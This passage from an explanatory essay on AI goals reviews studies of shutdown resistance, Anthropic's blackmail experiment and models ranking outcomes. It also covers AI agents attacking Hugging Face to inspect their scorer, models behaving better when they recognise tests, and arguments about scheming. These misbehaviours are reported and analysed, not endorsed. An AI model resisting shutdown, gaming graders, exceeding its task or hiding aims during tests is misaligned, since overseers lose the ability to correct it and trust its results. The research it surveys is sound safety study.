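*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona representation before any harmful fine-tuning, then intervenes on it and compares the effect with that of random interventions. This answers the objection that the representation merely describes models that are already misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) finds that harmful fine-tuning strengthens features for roleplay, sarcasm and manipulation and weakens those for refusal and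 for the model's identity as an assistant. However, most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment, so a change of persona does not fully describe what fine-tuning did.

The models that Dubiński and colleagues studied gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on unrelated subjects when a cue was present. A simple triggered response tied to code should affect only answers about code. A persona that appears in certain contexts fits both the dependence on a cue and the range of misbehaviour better than a single harmful goal or a narrow reflex. It would also explain why a model can have a good record on one set of questions and a bad one on another.

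The persona account leaves the question of goals partly open. In a long task, a model that imitates a villain may take the steps a villain would take to reach a goal. Wang and colleagues report that training models to exploit flaws in real coding tests did not cause broad misalignment but did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. Deception and sabotage could serve a goal more effectively than openly villainous advice.

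### Do the answers form a consistent ranking?

A more direct way to look for a language model's values is to ask it to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (early 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and required each to name the one it preferred. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, then fitted scores to the answers.

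Their scoring method resembles the Boltzmann-rational model, but it gives each outcome its own amount of randomness. An outcome x has an average score μ_x and a variance σ_x², which measures how much its score fluctuates between choices. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x rather than y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average scores are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

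If a model's choices between outcomes reflect a ranking, they should rarely go in circles, with x over y, y over z and z over x. Random choices among three outcomes form a circle a quarter of the time. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, this happened less than 1% of the time. Larger models also gave more decisive answers that depended less on how the question was framed. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models and could guide their actions.

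Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such answers reveal stable values. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four possible answers. When they reversed the order of the answers, or asked for a number instead of the answer's text, without changing the question's meaning, every model's answers shifted significantly.

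To judge the size of the shifts, they converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them with differences between 15 countries, whose average answers had a standard deviation of 0.114. The changes in format often had a larger effect than this. The differences between countries were small, though, since one step on a four-point scale is 0.33, about three times the standard deviation. Still, changing the order of the answers could change which country's opinions a model appeared to share.

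The two findings can both be true, because a model could rank outcomes consistently in one format and rank them differently in another. Mazeika and colleagues tried to remove the effect of option order by averaging over both orders, but averaging can also hide that effect. A model that always picks the first option would appear indifferent between the outcomes, like the corridor agent that steps right wherever the lamp and food are.

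Khan and colleagues also report that some of Mazeika's broad findings do not replicate when the model is allowed to say it is indifferent. This is a serious problem for claims about how much a model values something, since a forced choice can turn a negligible difference into an apparent preference. It is less of a problem for the finding about circular preferences, because a model that picked at random whenever it was indifferent would produce them much more than 1% of the time.

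Even if a model's ranking of outcomes is stable, the model is only ranking descriptions of them. Choosing the description of a pet parrot doesn't produce a parrot, and the ranking may reflect which outcomes the training text presents as desirable. To connect the ranking to a goal, researchers would have to show that it predicts what the model does when its actions have consequences.

### Goals that the user supplies

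Researchers can give a language model a goal as an instruction, so they can also study how well it pursues a known goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues applied their measure, which accounts for an agent's abilities, to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI in tasks that require several abilities together. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, meaning they did not make full use of the abilities they had shown in separate tests.

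This result makes it harder to infer a model's goals from its failures, because a model that falls short of the intended goal may be pursuing another one or may not be making full use of its skills. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an agent that coped with changes that left a grid task equally difficult, but whose behaviour was affected by irrelevant objects that resembled goals. An observer who saw the agent approach such an object might conclude that it preferred the object when it was only distracted.

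Other researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the model's answers. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats the output of a model trained on human feedback as expert behaviour and looks for a reward function that separates this output from alternatives by the largest margin. The aim is to recover the reward used in training, but if the model learned a proxy for it, the method may recover the proxy instead.

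*IR³* (2026) uses a similar calculation to check a finished model. It represents the recovered reward as a separate network and searches that network for features associated with reward hacking (earning a high score in an unintended way). This could give auditors specific suspicions to test. Since some reward always fits the model's behaviour, the recovered one is informative only if it also predicts the model's answers to kinds of prompts that the auditors did not use to compute it.

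### Why did models resist shutdown?

In 2025, the research group Palisade reported that some language models interfered with a shutdown in order to finish a set of maths problems, and many readers took this as a sign of a survival drive. The report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, found that clearer instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the behaviour, but that OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted.

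Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran a similar experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Partway through the problems, the model learned that continuing would shut down its machine, which meant that it could not hand in its answers. They counted the model as complying only if it continued immediately. Each version had 1,000 runs:

| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
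|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The model complied with the shutdown in 7% of runs, but the other 93% is not the rate at which it fought the shutdown, because saving its work or trying to submit early also counted as non-compliance. In the runs where it had a warning but did not comply, its reasoning was about finishing the task or keeping its progress.

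The last row is the most useful for identifying a goal. A model with the goal of surviving would have a reason to resist both before and after finishing the problems, but a model with the goal of finishing them would have a reason only before. Gemini's behaviour was consistent with the second goal, as was that of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. These runs could still have missed a rare tendency to resist. If a model resisted in one run out of 1,000 on average, an experiment with 1,000 runs would miss it more than a third of the time.

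Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models and also connects the behaviour with unfinished tasks. It confirms that wording matters, and finds that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most general instructions. Palisade's clearer wording did not eliminate the resistance, and in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment it was less effective than their own wording. So part of the disagreement about whether clear instructions remove the behaviour is over which instructions count as clear.

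The two sides also disagree about what the behaviour means for safety. One critic replied to Rajamanoharan and Nanda that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any task, so a model need not value survival for its own sake to be dangerous. The critic argued that the model recognised that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, but gave more weight to an explicit instruction. Nanda answered that a goal taken from the prompt is much easier to control than one the model carries between situations. The experiment supports his view that this goal came from the prompt, but it does not show whether instructions would be enough in longer tasks, where developers cannot list every harmful shortcut in advance.

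Another commenter pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which most models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even without an explicit goal. Anthropic's researchers could not say how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, from bad reasoning or from suspicion about the set-up.

### Inferring motives from written reasoning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and two independent organisations published reports on 26 August, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The two organisations were METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. METR staff and a Redwood researcher tried to establish why the agents had attacked the company.

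METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions with their unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. It concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the program that would score the agents' work. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

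Part of the evidence comes from an AI system that labelled the reasons in the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several labels. The system found an interest in the scoring program in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so the labels overlap too much to separate the two motives. When it had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart and that its staff had no time to check the labels closely.

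The agents' behaviour provides better evidence. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, so they had little to gain from stealing answers. But they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers, which gave them a reason to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on such a check. An observer who knew the true set-up but not the agents' mistaken belief would have found their behaviour baffling or attributed the wrong goal to them.

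Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for others, which a wish for a high score does not explain. In their reasoning, they described this as altruism or loyalty to the group. METR notes that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, and that they may instead have treated messages from other agents as instructions. The chains of thought alone are not enough to tell whether the agents were concerned for others or had a trained habit of cooperating that they described as concern.

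METR found that agents that aimed to disguise their actions showed little sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, which is some reason to take the reasoning seriously. It also found that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Those agents probably did not simply misunderstand the rules.

METR says its account is uncertain. Its staff relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although about 5% of the agents were copies of that model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no access to the unreleased model behind the other roughly 95%, so they could not rerun the events with one thing changed. Unlike Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who could test their explanation by rewriting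 an instruction, METR could not find out whether the agents would still attack if told that nobody would check their methods.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each, and good behaviour in the test is then weak evidence about the rest. Suppose a model with a harmful goal has a 50% chance of being exposed by each of ten independent tests if it takes them for real situations. It would pass all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts, so a perfect record would be strong evidence that a model was harmless. The same record could be much weaker evidence if the model could recognise the tests.

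Now suppose the harmful model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. It passes each test with a probability of 0.95 and all ten with a probability of about 0.6. A harmless model would pass them all, so a perfect record now favours harmlessness by less than 2 to 1, compared with about 1,000 to 1 before. The researchers would need about 135 tests to restore the original strength of evidence. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would distinguish it from a harmless one.

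Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle it had to solve. It did so in 33% of non-compliant runs without advance warning and 89% of those with it. A model that treats the message as part of the puzzle may get round the shutdown because solving the puzzle seems to require it. But the researchers give no comparable figures for runs in which Gemini complied, so the suspicion may have been just as common there and may not have caused the resistance.

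A model can behave differently in tests and in ordinary use without knowing that it is being tested. The fine-tuned models that behaved well on standard questions and badly with a coding template were responding to features of the prompt, and the experiments gave no evidence that they were hiding a goal. Standard questions can miss bad behaviour whether a model is responding to a cue or hiding a goal, but the two cases need different tests. If researchers know what the harmful training data contained, they can expose a learned cue by using prompts that resemble that data. To test a model that is trying to pass, they need situations that it cannot distinguish from real use.

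The agents that attacked Hugging Face present a further difficulty, because they knew they were being evaluated and much of their reasoning was about how to satisfy the scorer. Their behaviour is good evidence of how far such agents may go for a passing score, but it does not settle what the same model would do in work that nobody scores. METR's investigation did not cover how the agents would behave in other circumstances.

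## Is there a fact about which goal a network has?

METR could not tell whether the agents that took risks for one another were concerned for the group or had a trained habit of cooperating. Asking which it was assumes that these are different facts about a network. Some researchers accept this because they think a goal is a specific part of the process that produces an agent's actions. Others think "goal" is only a name for a pattern in those actions.

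### Goals as objectives that guide a search

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Because this definition depends on the system's algorithm rather than its behaviour, a planner that searches for routes to the lamp has a goal, while a lookup table that makes the same moves does not. They draw a similar distinction between plants, which follow responses that evolution selected, and people, who also plan for ends of their own and so do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers.

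The definition leads to a prediction about distribution shift. Suppose every door in an agent's training mazes is red, and the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects. If the agent chooses each move by searching for ways to reach something red, it should reach the red objects competently. If it relies on a set of separate habits, there is less reason to expect coherent behaviour. But Hubinger and colleagues concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent goal. The Sokoban agent is a difficult case because it forms plans and repairs bad ones, yet researchers found no sign that it compares plans by their predicted value.

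### Goals as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose ideas inspired the agents-and-devices test, set a different standard. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that a system has particular beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires. He had earlier reported a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". No line of the program specified this tendency, which came from the other things the program did, but an opponent who knew about it could predict the program's play.

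In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that such a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data. He considered pictures of black and white bars, each made of 900 dots, with some of the dots changed at random. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Saying "bars" and listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are changed, 422 if 10% are changed and 730 if 25% are changed. At 50%, the exceptions take all 900 bits, and no pattern is left.

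The same calculation works for an agent that has made 900 choices between left and right. If "it goes to the lamp" correctly predicts 90% of them, stating the goal and listing its exceptions takes slightly less than half as many bits as listing every choice. A goal can therefore be more or less real.

Two observers might also describe one agent by different goals, each with its own exceptions, and Dennett held that there need be no deeper fact about who is right. In the corridor's training runs, "go to the food" and "go to the lamp" describe the agent equally well. But the descriptions also cover situations the agent has not met, and there is usually a fact about where it would walk if someone moved the lamp. Dennett's view would leave nothing to discover only if two goals predicted the agent's behaviour equally well in every such situation.

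### The case against goal realism

Belrose and Pope (2024) reject inner goals more firmly in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to an argument Joe Carlsmith set out in a report on scheming, where scheming means that an AI system hides its real aims to gain power later. The argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, because many different goals could lead a system to scheme and only a few specific ones would make it behave well without scheming.

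Belrose and Pope reply that similar reasoning would show that networks can't generalise. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Nearly all the functions that correctly add 992 of these pairs give wrong answers for most of the others, yet a network trained on 992 pairs learns to add new ones. A defender could answer that the counting argument works for goals but not for behaviours, because goals come first and explain the behaviours. Belrose and Pope call this view goal realism and argue against it in four steps.

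They begin with the "goal slot", a part of the network that engineers could edit to make the rest of the network pursue a different goal. They doubt that training produces one, because a network that could pursue any goal would have to store information that is useless for its current task, and a specialised network needs fewer resources.

They add that even a network with an explicit inner objective might not behave as that objective suggests. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation. A classifier, a network trained to sort examples, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's behaviour depends largely on which plans the language model tends to propose. With more plans to choose from, the system would tend to find ones that fool the classifier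 rather than become cunning at avoiding lawsuits. For example, it might pick a plan that tells staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

Belrose and Pope next use an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that snaps at dots eats as well as a frog that snaps at flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, conclude instead that the frog has no goal precise enough to be specifically about flies or about dots.

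Finally, they argue that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation, since a change that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals.

Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, the view that a network learns heuristics that particular contexts activate, which people may or may not find it convenient to summarise as a goal. On this view, we should predict a system's goals from the behaviour in its training data. They admit that this leaves open which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations, so their view gives little guidance about a network after a distribution shift.

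The hospital example also supports less than they claim. Suppose the language model proposes the "never operate" plan once in 10,000 attempts and the classifier rates it lowest of all plans. With 10 proposals, the system picks that plan about 0.1% of the time, but with 100,000 it almost always does. "Find the plan that this classifier rates lowest" accurately describes this system, unlike "avoid lawsuits", and anyone who knew the classifier and the number of proposals could have predicted the change. The inner objective matters a great deal, but it is a mistake to assume that it corresponds to the real-world quantity the classifier was trained to estimate.

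### Explosions, pawns and birth rates

Something can be real without being fundamental. One critic of the essay pointed out that there is no minimum number of splitting atoms that makes a nuclear explosion, yet explosions are real enough to predict and avoid. The critic added that even if there is no fact about whether a system's goal is flies or black dots, the system could still be dangerously good at producing flies that are also black dots.

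The same critic compared two ways of describing a chess program. Players rarely have reason to promote a pawn to a knight, so a list of the program's past habits might not include that move. The description "It is trying to win" predicts the move in a position where it is the best one. This is a good argument that attributing a goal can do more than summarise recorded behaviour. The argument works better for chess, which has far too many positions to list in a table, than for the corridor, where a table with one bit for each of the 294 arrangements could store every move. Even so, success in new positions does not establish that the program searches, because the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo plays well without searching.

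*Chess bots do not have goals* replies that many objectives are equivalent to trying to win when the only options are legal chess moves. Few of them would still amount to trying to win in the wider world, and training does not select for those few. This is compatible with the argument it answers, which is about new positions on the board rather than new kinds of action. A program may reliably find an unfamiliar promotion and have no tendency to bribe its opponent. A co-author later said that they had not meant to deny that some AI systems are well described as having goals.

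Other critics defended the idea of inner goals by appealing to compression. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Evan Hubinger objected that the essay counts the wrong things. If programs are padded to a fixed length with irrelevant material, a shorter program has more versions because it leaves more room for padding. Suppose a network's weights can hold 100 bits. If a list of habits takes 80 bits, the remaining 20 can be anything, so about a million settings of the weights contain the list. If a search procedure with a goal does the same job in 60 bits, about a trillion settings contain it. A second commenter argued that networks should learn general-purpose search for the same reason that they generalise instead of memorising.

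These invented numbers are based on the assumption that the search procedure is shorter, which is the point in dispute. One of the essay's authors replied that nobody had defined "search" clearly enough to tell, and that networks were either biased against it or biased only towards harmless kinds. The commenter conceded that no rigorous definition or formal proof existed yet, and doubted that compression favours general-purpose search in current designs. The argument is therefore more a hypothesis about future networks than evidence about those researchers have tested.

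The commenter also objected that the essay's approach amounts to behaviourism, which psychologists had good reasons to abandon. The author accepted the comparison and argued that behaviourism suits AI better than people, because the training equations directly raise and lower the probabilities of actions. But these equations apply only to situations that occur in training, and policies with the same probabilities there can behave differently elsewhere.

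That difficulty also affects Belrose and Pope's claim that training only has to produce systems that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to encounter. Critics pointed out that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet birth rates have fallen, reaching 0.78 children per woman in South Korea. One author replied that the modern world was not a relevant situation for evolution, and the critics objected that people encountered it all the same. Networks also encounter situations that their training did not cover.

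### Separate desires in shared weights

An older argument casts doubt on beliefs and desires in general. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon considered what would follow if minds were networks with distributed weights. We normally treat beliefs and desires as separate states, any of which can cause an action while others play no part in it. Their example is Alice, who has two reasons to go to her office: to send e-mail and to talk to her assistant. We assume there is a fact about whether one of these reasons or both made her go today.

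Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true, then trained a second network on the same statements plus one more. No part of the second network stored the extra statement, and its weights differed from the first network's throughout. They argued that if our minds work like this, there are no separate beliefs for our ordinary explanations to refer to.

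A similar question about goals arises for Brown and Young's agents. If an agent's values for red and for crosses add up, it makes little sense to ask which value led it to choose a red cross, because both contributed to every such choice.

The philosopher Andy Clark, among others, replied that separate states can exist at a higher level of description than individual weights. One example is NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. When researchers grouped its internal activations by similarity, vowels fell into one large group and consonants into another. Networks with different starting weights formed similar groups. Separate states may therefore be easy to find in a network's activations even when they are impossible to find in its weights.

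Later experiments on networks support this reply, at least for some states. The maze agent's cheese channels suggest a fairly separate state, although it is more like a belief about where the cheese is than a desire for the cheese. Researchers found nothing comparable for the corner. Distributed weights do not rule out separate states, but not every goal that helps us describe a network corresponds to one.

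In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein compared language models with several philosophical theories of mind. They argued that the models meet the main conditions for having internal representations. Desires also require robust dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence that language models have such dispositions inconclusive.

### Motivations that training selects

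We can predict a network's motives without first deciding how it stores them, as Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to do in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They call any computation that influences an AI system's actions a cognitive pattern. Training by reward strengthens patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result, which can be as large as gaining long-term power or as small as closing every bracket in a piece of code.

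Mallen and Shlegeris say that this models only inputs and outputs, and they don't claim that the system contains a part shaped like a motivation. They also admit that the model can describe any behaviour, because one can give the system a separate motive in each context to do exactly what it does there. Such motives predict nothing, like the bottle cap's goal of behaving like a bottle cap. The model becomes informative only when combined with assumptions about which motives training would favour.

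Take a system that writes code and earns reward for passing tests and pleasing an automated grader. It could earn the maximum by seeking reward itself, by scheming (behaving well so that its developers deploy it and it can then pursue some long-term aim), or by acting on a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing graders. At their best, all three produce the same behaviour in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) explains that the difference still matters once the system is in use, because a system that seeks long-term power might disable its oversight, while one with a mixture of narrow motives is unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently.

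In their account, tendencies learned from text can influence a system's motives alongside selection. These tendencies can survive training because training often fails to find the best-rewarded behaviour. Varied training should favour general motives, because a system with only narrow ones may have none that suits a new task. But if developers use just a few kinds of reward, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

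Some experiments could separate these possibilities. For example, developers could credibly offer a system high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that its developers will then retrain it, while one that wants to keep its influence should refuse. The test is better at identifying reward-seekers than schemers, since a harmless system would refuse too. The 2026 post adds that the model leaves out the effects of a system's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motives. A system that reconsidered its aims while in use could acquire new aims that no reward had selected.

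### What experiments could settle

The three main positions often disagree about the word "goal" while agreeing about what an agent will do:

| Agent in the corridor | Hubinger and colleagues | Dennett | Belrose and Pope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for moves that lead to the lamp | Has the lamp as its goal | Has the lamp as its goal | We can describe it as seeking the lamp |
| Uses a table with the same moves | Has no goal | Has the lamp as its goal, if this describes its moves more briefly | We can describe it as seeking the lamp |
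| Goes to the lamp if it is on the right, otherwise to the food | Depends on how it computes its moves | Has a conditional goal, if nothing simpler predicts as well | Has learned two context-dependent heuristics |

All three could accept the same prediction of each agent's behaviour. Another philosophical tradition holds that an inner state is about whatever it was selected to respond to. On such an account, the CoinRun agent might count as aiming at the coin, because training rewarded reaching coins. That would be a different use of the word "goal", and adopting it would not require predicting that the agent would turn back for a misplaced coin.

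The difference between the planner and the table is more than verbal if someone is going to modify them. Engineers could redirect the planner in every arrangement by replacing "lamp" with "food" in its objective, but they would have to rewrite the table entry by entry. Further training could also affect the two very differently. This is a problem for Belrose and Pope's last step, because two networks can behave identically in every situation and still differ in a way that has practical consequences.

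Whether larger networks and more varied tasks lead to general-purpose search is an empirical question, and so is whether a given motive survives a distribution shift. *From personas to intentions* argues that most existing studies of personas describe behaviour in familiar conditions, but researchers need evidence that distinguishes between rival motives in unfamiliar ones. It adds that the structure responsible for a model's behaviour may have no description in ordinary language. "Concern for the group" and "a habit of cooperating" could both be poor descriptions of METR's agents.

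An experiment could still give a more definite answer about whether the agents are concerned for the group or have a fixed habit of sharing. Researchers could convince copies of the agents that sharing information would now make the rest of the group fail. Agents concerned for the group should stop sharing and look for another way to help, while agents with a fixed habit should carry on. If they stopped, the researchers could try situations in which helping required something the agents had never done in training. Once people agreed on the results of all such tests and on how the agents would respond to retraining, any remaining question about whether the concern was real would be about how to use the word "concern".
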